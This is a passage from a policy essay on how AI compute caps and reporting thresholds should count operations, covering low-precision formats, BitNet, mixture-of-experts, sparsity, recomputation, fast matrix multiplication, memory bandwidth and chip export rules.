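Operations of the same bit width can also differ in value. In another of Nvidia's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36 per cent more tokens in MXFP4 than in NVFP4 to reach the same loss, yet TPP would weight multiplications in both formats at 4 bits.

FP4 training has since moved beyond experiments. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026, has 120 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion of them for each token. Nvidia pre-trained it on 25 trillion tokens, largely in NVFP4. The standard formula gives 6 × 1.2 × 10^10 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. If that limit weighted operations by bit width, with a 16-bit operation counting as 1, the run would count as only about 4.5 × 10^23 operations and would be legal.

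For a cap meant to limit capability, counting all operations equally, regardless of format, is the safer choice. It may overstate the value of FP4 operations by about a factor of two, but it doesn't give developers a larger allowance for adopting a format they want to use anyway.

### BitNet

BitNet, a model design from Microsoft researchers, uses even lower precision. In its original form, every weight in the main layers is +1 or −1. Multiplying an input by such a weight either leaves the input unchanged or reverses its sign, so a chip can replace these multiplications with additions and subtractions.

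Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the usual 6 operations per parameter per token to as little as 0.16. They base the estimate on energy use. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they take 7.66 picojoules for FP16 arithmetic (5.21 for multiplication and 2.45 for addition) and 0.20 picojoules for BitNet's. The ratio is about 38, and 6 divided by 38 is about 0.16. The energy figures are too large for single operations on a modern chip and are probably totals for a longer calculation, but the estimate uses only their ratio.

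The result contradicts the study's own recommendation of equal counting, under which an addition counts as one operation however little energy it takes. The study also advises developers to count the operations they actually perform instead of full-precision equivalents, but 0.16 is a full-precision equivalent because it expresses low-energy additions as a fraction of an FP16 operation.

Applying the figure to training raises another problem. The footnote that derives it describes it as an estimate for inference, but the 6 in the formula is for training. Inference takes only 2 operations per parameter per token, and dividing that by 38 gives about 0.05. During training, BitNet keeps a high-precision copy of each weight, because adjustments are usually too small to turn +1 into −1 in one step. Calculating those adjustments still requires ordinary multiplications of inputs by errors.

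If all operations count equally, BitNet training can take 4 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. The usual figure comes from three matrix products, each of which takes two operations per weight. In BitNet, the forward pass needs only one addition or subtraction per weight. Passing the error back through the layers uses the same simplified weights, so it can also take one operation. Calculating the weight adjustments still takes two. If the developer trains on ordinary chips that multiply by +1 and −1 in the usual way, the total is still 6.

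The choice of how to count can determine whether a model is monitored. In 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, whose weights can be −1, 0 or +1. It has about 2 billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and performs about as well as conventional models of similar size. Its training comes to 4.8 × 10^22 operations if we count 6 per parameter per token, and 3.2 × 10^22 if we count 4. Both totals are above 10^22, the level at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. If we count 0.16, the total is about 1.3 × 10^21, and the draft would not require monitoring.

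### 64-bit arithmetic from 8-bit parts

Chips built for AI can do far more low-precision operations per second than high-precision ones. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 67 trillion in FP64. The Ozaki scheme uses low-precision hardware to do high-precision calculations.

The scheme splits each number into smaller pieces, much as 4,321 can be split into 43 hundreds and 21 ones. To multiply 4,321 by 8,765, one can multiply 43 and 21 each by 87 and 65, then shift the four products and add them. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits, which fill eight slices of up to 7 digits each. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of another takes 64 small multiplications, but 28 of them affect only digits that FP64 would round away, so 36 are enough. The scheme does this for whole matrices at once, replacing one FP64 matrix multiplication with 36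 in INT8.

Under equal counting, the same task therefore takes 36 times as many operations on the INT8 units, leaving aside the work of splitting and recombining. Weighting by bits gives 36 × 8 = 288 for INT8 and 64 for FP64, a ratio of 4.5. Counting one-bit products gives much closer totals, 36 × 64 = 2,304 for INT8 and 53 × 53 = 2,809 for FP64, because splitting a number into k parts turns one multiplication into about k² smaller ones, and the size of a multiplier circuit also grows with the square of the width.

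Even that agreement does not hold for a newer version of the scheme. The newer version divides the numbers by about 15 small integers and keeps only the remainders. It then multiplies the remainders and recovers the full result with the Chinese remainder theorem. This takes about 15 INT8 matrix multiplications instead of 36, and about 960 one-bit products for each FP64 multiplication. No fixed table of weights can give all methods of doing the same arithmetic an equal count.

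APP fails badly when INT8 units are used to emulate FP64 operations. If each FP64 operation takes 15 INT8 operations, an H100's INT8 units could in principle do the equivalent of 132 trillion FP64 operations per second, about twice what its FP64 units can do. A chip with the same INT8 units but no FP64 units would have an APP of zero.

Splitting wide operations into narrower ones raises the count, so it doesn't help a developer stay under an AI cap. A developer could instead pack two narrow numbers into a wide one, turning 10^26 INT8 operations into 5 × 10^25 FP64 operations. But an H100 performs only 67 trillion FP64 operations per second, so the run would take about 207 million chip-hours instead of 14 million, roughly fifteen times as many.

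That overhead is large enough to discourage most developers, though future chips might reduce it. Limiting the unit to 32-bit numbers removes the advantage in this example, because a 64-bit multiplication then counts as several operations. Narrower operations could still count as one each, so all the formats that developers normally use in training would still count equally.

### Chips that favour FP4

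Halving the bit width doubles the H100's speed, so bit weighting gives the same TPP at both widths. Some newer chips don't follow this pattern. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra peaks at about 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4, three times as many, so its TPP is 40,000 in FP8 and 60,000 in FP4.

An inspector who knows only the chip-hours can no longer ignore the number format. To get a safe ceiling, the inspector has to assume FP4, which overstates the bit-weighted work of an FP8 run by half. Under equal counting, the same assumption would triple the count, so bit weighting still gives the smaller error.

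Under any of the rules, faster FP4 makes a run of a given size easier to hide. At full speed, a training run of 10^24 operations, MIRI's proposed limit, takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100s in FP16. On Blackwell Ultra chips in FP4, it takes about 18,500 chip-hours, so 110 chips could finish in a week. Monitors who look for forbidden runs by tracking large clusters would have to track much smaller ones, even if the cap never changed.

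## Should skipped, repeated or avoidable operations count?

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives a nominal count, the number of operations a standard method would need for the task. The executed count is the number the chips carry out. The formula works well for conventional models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that includes attention over long texts, a difference of about 6 per cent. The nominal and executed counts can differ much more when chips skip part of the work, repeat it or use a method with fewer steps.

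### Mixture-of-experts models

In a conventional ("dense") model, every token passes through nearly every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The chips skip the arithmetic for the other experts. The parameters that a token passes through are called its active parameters.

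For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, the earlier total of 1.8 × 10^24 operations is based on only the 12 billion active parameters. Counting all 120 billion gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues use active parameters. The European Commission's guidelines use total parameters in the formula, but offer it only for dense models. A developer who overlooked that restriction would overstate Nemotron's compute tenfold.

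Readers can also misread the word "active". In fine-tuning, developers often freeze some parameters, which saves the 2 operations per token needed to work out how each of those parameters should change. For this case, Erben and colleagues give the formula (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × tokens, where "active" has to mean "not frozen". But the same paragraph of their guidance also uses "active" for the parameters that a token passes through. Someone who applied the formula to Nemotron with that second meaning would get 1.26 × 10^25 operations, seven times too many.

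Counting only active parameters reflects the operations the hardware performs, but it understates what the developer gains. Different tokens use different experts, so all of the experts add to what the model can learn. In 2021 Google researchers reported that their Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, trained up to seven times faster than a comparable dense model with the same computational resources. A developer under a cap on executed operations can therefore get a better model within the same limit by adding experts, though this requires more memory.

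### Multiplying by zero

A finer kind of skipping, 2:4 sparsity, sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. Suppose four weights are 3, 0, 0 and 5, and their inputs are 2, 7, 1 and 4. An ordinary multiplier uses four multiplications to calculate 6 + 0 + 0 + 20 = 26. Nvidia's recent chips can store just the 3 and the 5 with their positions, then multiply them by the matching inputs, 2 and 4, to get 26 with two multiplications.

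Erben and colleagues count only operations that involve non-zero parameters. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count every operation that the hardware carries out, including multiplications by zero. The two rules give the same count for inactive experts, and also for 2:4 sparsity if the chip skips the zeros. If a developer trains the sparse model on a chip that does not skip them, Casper and colleagues would count twice as many operations as Erben and colleagues for the product of weights and inputs.

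Casper and colleagues also mention dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. There is good reason not to subtract these zeros, because the chip still multiplies by them and the technique improves the model. Another reason is that a developer could find zeros almost anywhere. Some networks turn every negative intermediate value into zero, which can affect half the values or more, and an outsider can't check how many without access to the training data and the model. Erben and colleagues avoid most of this problem by excluding only zero parameters, since the 2:4 pattern is fixed in advance and easy to inspect.

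Their rule can still undercount a training run. Halving the parameter count in the formula cuts the total from 6 operations per original parameter to 3. The forward pass does fall from 2 to 1, and passing the error back can too if the zeros are suitably arranged. But calculating the weight changes means multiplying inputs by errors, and sparse weights don't by themselves make either of those sparse. That step still takes 2 operations, so the chips carry out at least 4 unless the developer also makes the inputs or errors sparse.

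Advertised chip speeds can include skipped operations. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second with 2:4 sparsity, twice the usual 989 trillion, but half of the higher figure is multiplications that the chip skips. Erben and colleagues advise using the corresponding peak speed when estimating the computation in sparse training from chip use. If they mean the advertised figure, the estimate will include the skipped operations, which their rule excludes.

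### Recomputing activations

The forward pass produces intermediate values, called activations, that the backward pass needs. To find how a weight should change, the chip multiplies the error at a layer's output by the value that went into the layer. Storing every activation for a large batch takes a lot of memory, so the developer can instead keep only the input to each layer and discard everything calculated inside it. When the backward pass reaches that layer, the chip runs the layer forward again from the stored input to recover the discarded values.

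Recomputing activations for the whole model adds about one forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from 6 to 8. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is 1.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^25. Many developers recompute only the parts that take a lot of memory and little arithmetic, which adds far fewer operations.

The Commission says developers need not count recomputation done to save memory. This fits its general rule of counting compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Apart from rounding, the finished model is the same whether the chips stored the activations or calculated them twice. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models and report totals a third apart because one had less memory.

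Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions let developers game the count. Suppose a cap of 10^24 operations excludes recomputation, and a monitor finds that a cluster has carried out 1.33 × 10^24. The developer says a quarter of those were recomputation. But the developer could have reached the same total by storing all the activations and training on a third more tokens. To tell the difference, the monitor would need to inspect the training program or its memory use.

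For a reporting threshold I would side with the Commission.

A false claim under a reporting rule deprives the public of a report, but under a cap the same claim would let a developer do a third more training than the law allows.

### Fast matrix multiplication

Chips can also reach the same answer by a method with fewer steps. Multiplying 43 by 21 digit by digit normally takes four small multiplications: 4 × 2, 4 × 1, 3 × 2 and 3 × 1. But only the sum of the two middle products is needed, and it equals (4 + 3) × (2 + 1) − 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 10. Three multiplications are enough, along with a few additions and subtractions.

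In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar saving for matrices. The standard method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 8 multiplications and 4 additions, while Strassen's uses 7 multiplications and, in a later version, 15 additions. If the entries are single numbers, this raises the total from 12 operations to 22. But each entry can be a large block of numbers, and multiplying large blocks takes far more operations than adding them. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, one round of Strassen's method cuts the count from 2 × 10^12 to about 1.75 × 10^12. Applying the method again to each of the seven block products cuts it further, and after five rounds the total is a little over half the standard count.

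Two rounds multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found a method with 48 for complex numbers, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the record for general number systems had stood for over half a century. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. The other operations are the drawback, as figures from Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, show:

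| Method for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Other operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen's method, two rounds, improved | 49 | 156 | 205 |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | 204 | 252 |

For large blocks, where only the multiplications matter much, going from 49 to 48 saves 2 per cent.

The theoretical limit is much lower. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reduced the best known growth rate for multiplying n × n matrices to about n^2.371177. By October OpenAI had reached n^2.25, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof also shows that matrices of every size n require at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

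This is a rare case in which a cap provably excludes a specific, useful task. With 10^26 operations, the standard method can multiply matrices with up to about 3.7 × 10^8 rows. Under OpenAI's bound, no method built from the four arithmetic operations can exceed about 5 × 10^11 rows. The previous limit was roughly 10^13 rows, based on the need to produce all n² entries of the n × n answer. However, the bound covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, and AI training can tolerate approximate answers.

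OpenAI also settled how many steps are needed for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about N log N steps for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the minimum is about N√(log N), where one step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. For a million samples, that means roughly 4.5 steps per sample instead of 20, a reduction by a factor of four or five at most. The constant factors left out of these formulas may cancel even that, and Maier expects practical software to keep the old method.

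### How LINPACK counts

Supercomputer rankings have dealt with avoidable operations for decades. The LINPACK benchmark times a computer as it solves n equations in n unknowns. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, removes one unknown at a time and takes about 2n³/3 operations. In the version with 1,000 equations, entrants may use any optimised program, but Netlib's *LINPACK Benchmark Ax=b* sets the operation count to that of standard Gaussian elimination. The score is this nominal count divided by the time.

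Suppose a computer solves the 1,000 equations in one second and scores 669 million operations per second. If a method with 20 per cent fewer operations takes 0.8 seconds, the score rises to 836 million because it is still calculated from 669 million operations, although the hardware is no faster. This was a practical concern by 1990, when *Using Strassen's Algorithm to Accelerate the Solution of Linear Systems*, by Bailey, Lee and Simon, described running Strassen's method on Cray supercomputers.

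The TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers therefore restricts the method as well. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires an algorithm that performs 2n³/3 operations, plus a smaller term that grows with n², in 64-bit arithmetic. The rule excludes Strassen's method, which TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* says would "distort the true execution rate". Strassen's method can also make rounding errors 10 to 100 times larger. The rule also excludes imitating floating-point arithmetic with integers, as the Ozaki scheme does.

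Under a cap, by contrast, developers want a low count. If the cap limits executed operations, developers could do almost twice as much training by using five rounds of Strassen's method, provided the rounding errors did no harm. A LINPACK-style rule would remove that advantage by counting 2·m·k·n operations for multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, however many operations the chips execute. The rule would not need to ban Strassen's method, and developers who used it would still save time and electricity.

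But LINPACK has only one task, and a cap would need a standard count for everything a developer might run. Choosing that count can be arbitrary. For example, computing the Fourier transform of a million samples by multiplying them by a million-by-million matrix would count as 2 × 10^12 operations. The fast Fourier transform takes about 2 × 10^7 steps, and engineers have used it for so long that nobody would call the larger figure the standard count. A developer who designs a model around a newer shortcut could argue that its lower count should be the standard too.

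### Matching the count to the purpose

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The developer recomputes all activations and uses one round of Strassen's method throughout. Ignoring the extra additions, the possible totals are:

| What counts | Operations per active parameter per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula with all parameters | 60 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
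| Standard formula with active parameters | 6 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus recomputation | 8 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Operations the chips execute | 7 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Executed operations without recomputation | 5.25 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The executed count, 1.4 × 10^25, is the right one for limiting hardware use because it includes multiplications by zero and repeated work, which also occupy chips and consume electricity.

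The standard formula with active parameters is better for estimating capability. Neither recomputation nor Strassen's method changes what the model learns, so neither should change the estimate. The formula still leaves out the benefit of the inactive experts, so a regulator who cares about capability should also ask for the total number of parameters.

A cap meant to limit what a developer can compute has to count every executed operation, whatever its stated purpose. Operations that the developer labels as recomputation could be doing something else, so excluding them without a limit would leave total computation uncapped. A nominal count that exceeds the executed count is acceptable for this purpose, because it only makes the cap stricter.

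A cap with more than one of these aims could count whichever is higher, the number of operations executed or the number given by the standard formula with active parameters. Using Strassen's method would then not allow extra training under the cap, and developers could not hide work by labeling it recomputation. Developers with little memory would have up to a third more operations counted for the same model, although they could avoid most of that increase by recomputing only the parts that need little arithmetic.

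## Should a cap also count memory traffic?

Even an exact count of executed operations leaves out much of what a computation requires, because a chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them. The weights of a large language model don't fit on the processor, so they are stored in memory chips next to it. The processor reads them at a limited speed, called the memory bandwidth. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, while its arithmetic units can do 989 × 10^12 FP16 operations per second. Unless a program uses each byte many times, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

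### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the effect with a formula known as the roofline model:

achieved rate = the smaller of peak rate and bandwidth × operations per byte

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary processor with a peak of 10^12 operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 50 billion bytes per second. A program must do at least 20 operations per byte to reach full speed on it. A program that does only 5 can't exceed a quarter of the peak, because bandwidth limits it. Real programs usually fall somewhat below this kind of ceiling.

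For the H100, the break-even point is 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Generating text for a single user needs far fewer. The model produces one token at a time and uses nearly every weight once per token. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, which is 1 operation per byte. The H100 therefore does at most 3.35 × 10^12 operations per second on this task, about 0.3 per cent of its peak.

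According to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), the shortest possible time per token is the bytes read divided by the memory bandwidth. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 16 GB of weights. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read them and would need 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic.

Serving many users together reduces memory traffic per token, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. With 295 users, reading the weights would no longer limit the chip's speed. But each user also has a stored context, the intermediate results kept for every earlier token in the conversation, and users with different conversations can't share it. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) analyses two models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Without a shared context, these layers stay between 5 and 22 times below the break-even point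 of two GPUs, however many users the chips serve at once. Only contexts shorter than about 200 tokens would avoid this problem.

Newer chips have not closed the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the H100 has more bandwidth than its predecessor, the A100, but needs more operations per byte to reach full speed because its arithmetic speed increased even more.

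The same number of operations can therefore take very different amounts of chip time. At 1 operation per byte of memory traffic, 10^24 FP16 operations take 83 million chip-hours on H100s, compared with 281,000 at full speed. An inspector who saw those 83 million chip-hours and assumed the usual 30 per cent utilisation would estimate 8.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly 90 times the true number.

### The energy of a memory read

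Reading data from external memory also takes far more energy than calculating with it. In Mark Horowitz's 2014 table, reading 64 bits from such memory takes at least 1,300 picojoules, or 650 for each 32-bit number, while multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory on the processor takes about 5 picojoules, so most of the energy in an external read goes to getting the data from outside the chip.

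The ratio is no better on recent hardware. The stacked memory next to AI processors uses roughly 4 picojoules per bit, or 64 for a 16-bit weight, while an FP16 operation uses about 0.15. When a chip generates text for one user, it uses 64 picojoules to read each weight and 0.3 for the arithmetic. At 295 operations per byte, the two amounts are much closer, at about 32 picojoules to read a byte and 44 for the arithmetic.

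### The least data a matrix multiplication can move

Training can reach hundreds of operations per byte because it multiplies large matrices, whose entries a chip can reuse. Suppose a processor has room for a little over a million numbers in its own fast memory and must multiply two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. If it fetched both factors for every multiplication, it would read 2 × 10^12 numbers. It can instead keep a 1,000 × 1,000 block of the answer in fast memory. For each column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second, it fetches 1,000 entries from each, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and adds the million products to the block. Each fetched number is then used in 1,000 multiplications, so the total falls to 2 × 10^9 numbers. In FP16 this is about 500 operations per byte, enough to keep an H100 busy.

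In 1981 Hong Jia-Wei and H. T. Kung proved that if the fast memory holds M numbers, the standard method of multiplying two n × n matrices must move at least on the order of n³/√M numbers between fast and slow memory, however its steps are ordered.

A later proof divides the run into stretches that each move M numbers. During one stretch, the processor can work with at most 2M entries of each of the three matrices, since M were already in fast memory and M more moved in or out. Each multiplication combines one entry from each input and contributes to one entry of the answer. With K entries of each matrix, at most K^1.5 multiplications are possible, a limit that square blocks reach. Each stretch therefore includes at most (2M)^1.5 multiplications, or about 2.8 × M^1.5. The full task has n³ multiplications, so it needs at least about n³ / (2.8 × M^1.5) stretches, which together move n³ / (2.8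 × √M) numbers. In the example that is 3.5 × 10^8 numbers, about a sixth of what the block method moves.

The bound applies only to the standard method. Strassen's method can move less data.

The √M in the formula matters most for a cap because a chip with four times as much fast memory can do the same multiplication with half the traffic. The number of bytes moved therefore depends on the chip as well as the task. If a rule limited only traffic, a developer could buy chips with more fast memory and do more arithmetic under the same limit.

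### Williams's theorem

A cap could instead limit the amount of memory a developer has. This would be easier to inspect than a count of operations, because memory chips are physical objects. But memory, unlike time, can be reused, as Lance Fortnow points out in *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (Communications of the ACM). A developer with a fixed amount of memory could therefore train for a week or for ten years.

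Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be run in about √(t log t) memory. The previous best bound, from the 1970s, was t / log t. For 10^26 steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is about 10^24 bits. The new one is about 9 × 10^13 bits, or 12 terabytes, which is the combined memory of about 145 H100s.

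The proof cuts the t-step run into blocks of b steps. In b steps, a tape head can reach only a short piece of its tape, so the result of a block depends on only a few earlier blocks: the one just before it and those that last changed the pieces of tape it uses. Each of these also depends on a few earlier blocks, so the final result is at the top of a tree with about t/b levels.

The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps an intermediate result of about b bits at every level, which adds up to t bits and saves no memory. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found an algorithm that uses much less. It adds new values to memory that already holds other data and subtracts them later, so all the levels can share the same b bits. Each level then needs only about log b bits of its own. The total is about b + (t/b) × log b bits, which is smallest when b is around √(t log t).

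The algorithm takes much more time because it evaluates the same blocks over and over. Williams notes that a single evaluation takes a number of steps exponential in b. For the 10^26-step run, that number would have about 28 trillion digits. The theorem therefore doesn't give a developer a practical way to train a frontier model on a few computers.

The result rules out treating a memory limit as a limit on steps. Williams derives from it that some problems can be solved in s memory cells, but every program that solves them on a multitape machine takes more than s^1.99 steps. The same is true for any exponent below 2, so better programming can't bring the number of steps down to one comparable to s.

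Random access is harder because a program that can jump to any address may use results from many earlier blocks at once. Williams's proof still works if the addresses are easy to calculate in advance, as they are for most of the arithmetic in a dense neural network. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) proves a similar bound directly for circuits, showing that a circuit with s gates can be evaluated in about √(s log s) memory. *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (Williams, 2026) announces further work with Danil Sibgatullin that goes beyond multitape machines.

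The known memory saving is much smaller for machines that toss coins. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) shows that 10^26 steps of such a machine can be simulated in about 10^25 bits of memory. By contrast, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that t steps of a one-tape machine need only about t^(2/5) bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes for 10^26 steps.

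It is still unknown whether a simulation could save memory without taking exponentially longer. Williams saw one reason to doubt it, which was that a sufficiently fast way of calculating one kind of polynomial used in such methods would disprove SETH. SETH is false, so that reason no longer applies.

The one practical effect of a memory limit is to restrict the size of the model. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, so 12 terabytes is enough for roughly 700 billion parameters. Developers who accept slower training can exceed that size by keeping some of the data on disk.

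### Bandwidth in export controls

American export rules have combined arithmetic and bandwidth in several ways. The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only if a chip reached both an arithmetic threshold and 600 GB per second of communication with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for China. These chips kept the AI arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but communicated at only 400 GB per second, so the controls did not apply.

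A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the communication test and relied on TPP, the bit-weighted measure of arithmetic speed, and on TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed and a TPP of about 2,370, half the main control level. But the H20 reads memory faster than the H100, at 4 × 10^12 bytes per second, so by the roofline formula it can generate text for a single user about 19 per cent faster.

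In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed it in a letter to the company rather than a published rule, and began granting licences that August.

A later version, the H20-3e, has even more memory bandwidth. *GQLA* (2026) puts the chip's break-even point at about 31 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H800. Software that does 100 operations per byte would be limited by memory bandwidth on the H800 and by arithmetic speed on the H20-3e.

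The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes memory bandwidth in a published test for AI processors. Chips for China and Macau that meet the TPP limit of 21,000 also need a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second to qualify for case-by-case review. DRAM is the external memory that AI chips normally use. A chip that exceeds either limit faces a presumption of denial, so lowering only one of the two figures no longer helps, although it did in 2022. AMD's MI325X, an example in the rule, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second.

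The rule also prevents a manufacturer from leaving memory out of the count by moving it further away, because traffic to distant memory chips must count as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report the interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package and the peak power, but the rule doesn't limit any of the three. An independent laboratory checks the performance figures before export.

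Trade rules can also use the two measures together to pick out a particular product. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that a 25 per cent American tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth within a specified range. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, falls within that TPP range.

### Chips without external memory

DRAM bandwidth only works as a measure if the chip uses DRAM. Groq's processors for running language models keep the weights in fast memory on the processor itself. The first chip has 230 MB of this memory and can read it at 80 × 10^12 bytes per second, about 24 times the H100's bandwidth, and a newer version reaches 150 × 10^12. Under the export rule's definition, both chips have a DRAM bandwidth of zero.

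The table applies the roofline formula to four chips in FP16. For Groq's chip, the last two columns use the speed of the on-chip memory.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth, GB per second | Operations per byte needed for full speed | Share of peak at 1 operation per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 295 | 0.3% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 206 | 0.5% |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 37 | 2.7% |
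| Groq, first chip | 6,000 | 0 | 2.4 | 43% |

Groq's chips have little memory capacity. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights fills about 70 of them, while a single H100 can hold it. The Groq chips then have to pass intermediate results to one another, but interconnect bandwidth doesn't capture much of the difference either. If each chip holds consecutive parts of the model, it sends only about 8 kilobytes per token to the next chip, while the chips together read 16 GB of weights from their own memory.

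A regulator could also count reads from on-chip memory, but it would be hard to decide which layers to include. Processors have several layers of memory, and the smallest, called registers, feed the arithmetic units directly. If every read from a register counted, each multiply-accumulate would include three reads, and the traffic count would be the operation count times a constant. If only some layers counted, manufacturers could move data into the uncounted layers.

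An arithmetic measure doesn't have this problem. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 GB of on-chip memory. It can also keep a model's weights out of DRAM while running the model, but its TPP is far above 21,000.

### One weighted unit or several limits

A single unit could combine computation and memory traffic by counting each byte that a chip reads from external memory as a fixed number of operations. If that number were 295, the total would track the time taken on an H100 to within a factor of two. This is because, under the roofline formula, a run takes as long as the slower of the two activities, and the sum of their times is never more than twice the longer one.

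The same charge would be badly wrong for other chips. Based on the table, it should be 37 operations per byte for an H20, and Groq's chip would have no traffic to charge for. A weighted unit also lets developers trade memory traffic against arithmetic. Suppose a training run takes 10^24 operations at 500 operations per byte. It reads 2 × 10^21 bytes, which adds 5.9 × 10^23 to the total. If a cap just allows this run, a developer who switches to chips with enough on-chip memory to avoid nearly all the external traffic can do 59 per cent more arithmetic, and so train on that much more data.

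Separate limits avoid that trade. A rule could set one limit for operations, another for memory traffic and a third for communication between chips, and require the developer to stay within all of them. The limit on operations would then mean the same thing on every chip. But regulators would need to justify and measure three numbers instead of one, and an honest developer might hit the memory limit with a run well within the other two.

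For training, the memory limit would add little. Large runs already do hundreds of operations per byte of memory traffic, and reading a weight more often doesn't improve the model.

The number of operations also determines how much text a given model can produce. At 10^20 executed operations per second, the limit in Aguirre's proposal, a model with 100 billion active parameters generates about 500 million tokens per second. This takes around 100,000 H100s with efficient batching. The same output would take about 30 million with one user per chip, if the model fitted on each of them. A limit on memory bandwidth is more useful for restricting who can acquire hardware that runs models quickly, which is the aim of the export rules.

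Limits on communication are easier to get around. When many chips train a model together, they ordinarily exchange their proposed weight changes after every batch. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which eight groups of chips train separately and exchange results only occasionally. In their experiments, it performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. A strict limit might slow a developer down but would not reliably stop a large run.

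A cap on operations does have to count one kind of memory access, the lookup that replaces a calculation. If four weights can each be +1 or −1, any four inputs have only 16 possible weighted sums. A program can calculate all 16 once, store them in a table, and reuse the table for thousands of rows of weights. For each group of four weights, it then does one lookup and one addition to the running total, instead of four additions or subtractions. Microsoft researchers used this approach in T-MAC, a 2024 program for running models with very narrow weights on ordinary processors.

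If lookups are free, replacing arithmetic with table lookups reduces the count by almost three-quarters without changing the result. Larger tables can replace more arithmetic, as long as they fit in fast memory. Random access machines prevent this undercounting by counting every copy as a step. A cap doesn't need to go that far, since ordinary reads would then far outnumber arithmetic operations in the total. It could instead count each lookup as the number of operations it replaces, which here is four per group of weights.

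## What is an operation on analog or neuromorphic hardware?

Analog hardware does arithmetic through a physical process, such as electric currents adding up in a wire. It represents numbers by continuous quantities like voltage or brightness, so there are no separate instructions to count. Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain and can be analog or digital. In many designs, its parts do little until a signal arrives, so the amount of work depends on the data. Developers still train the largest models on ordinary digital chips, but a cap that lasts for years needs a rule for these alternatives.

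### How a crossbar multiplies

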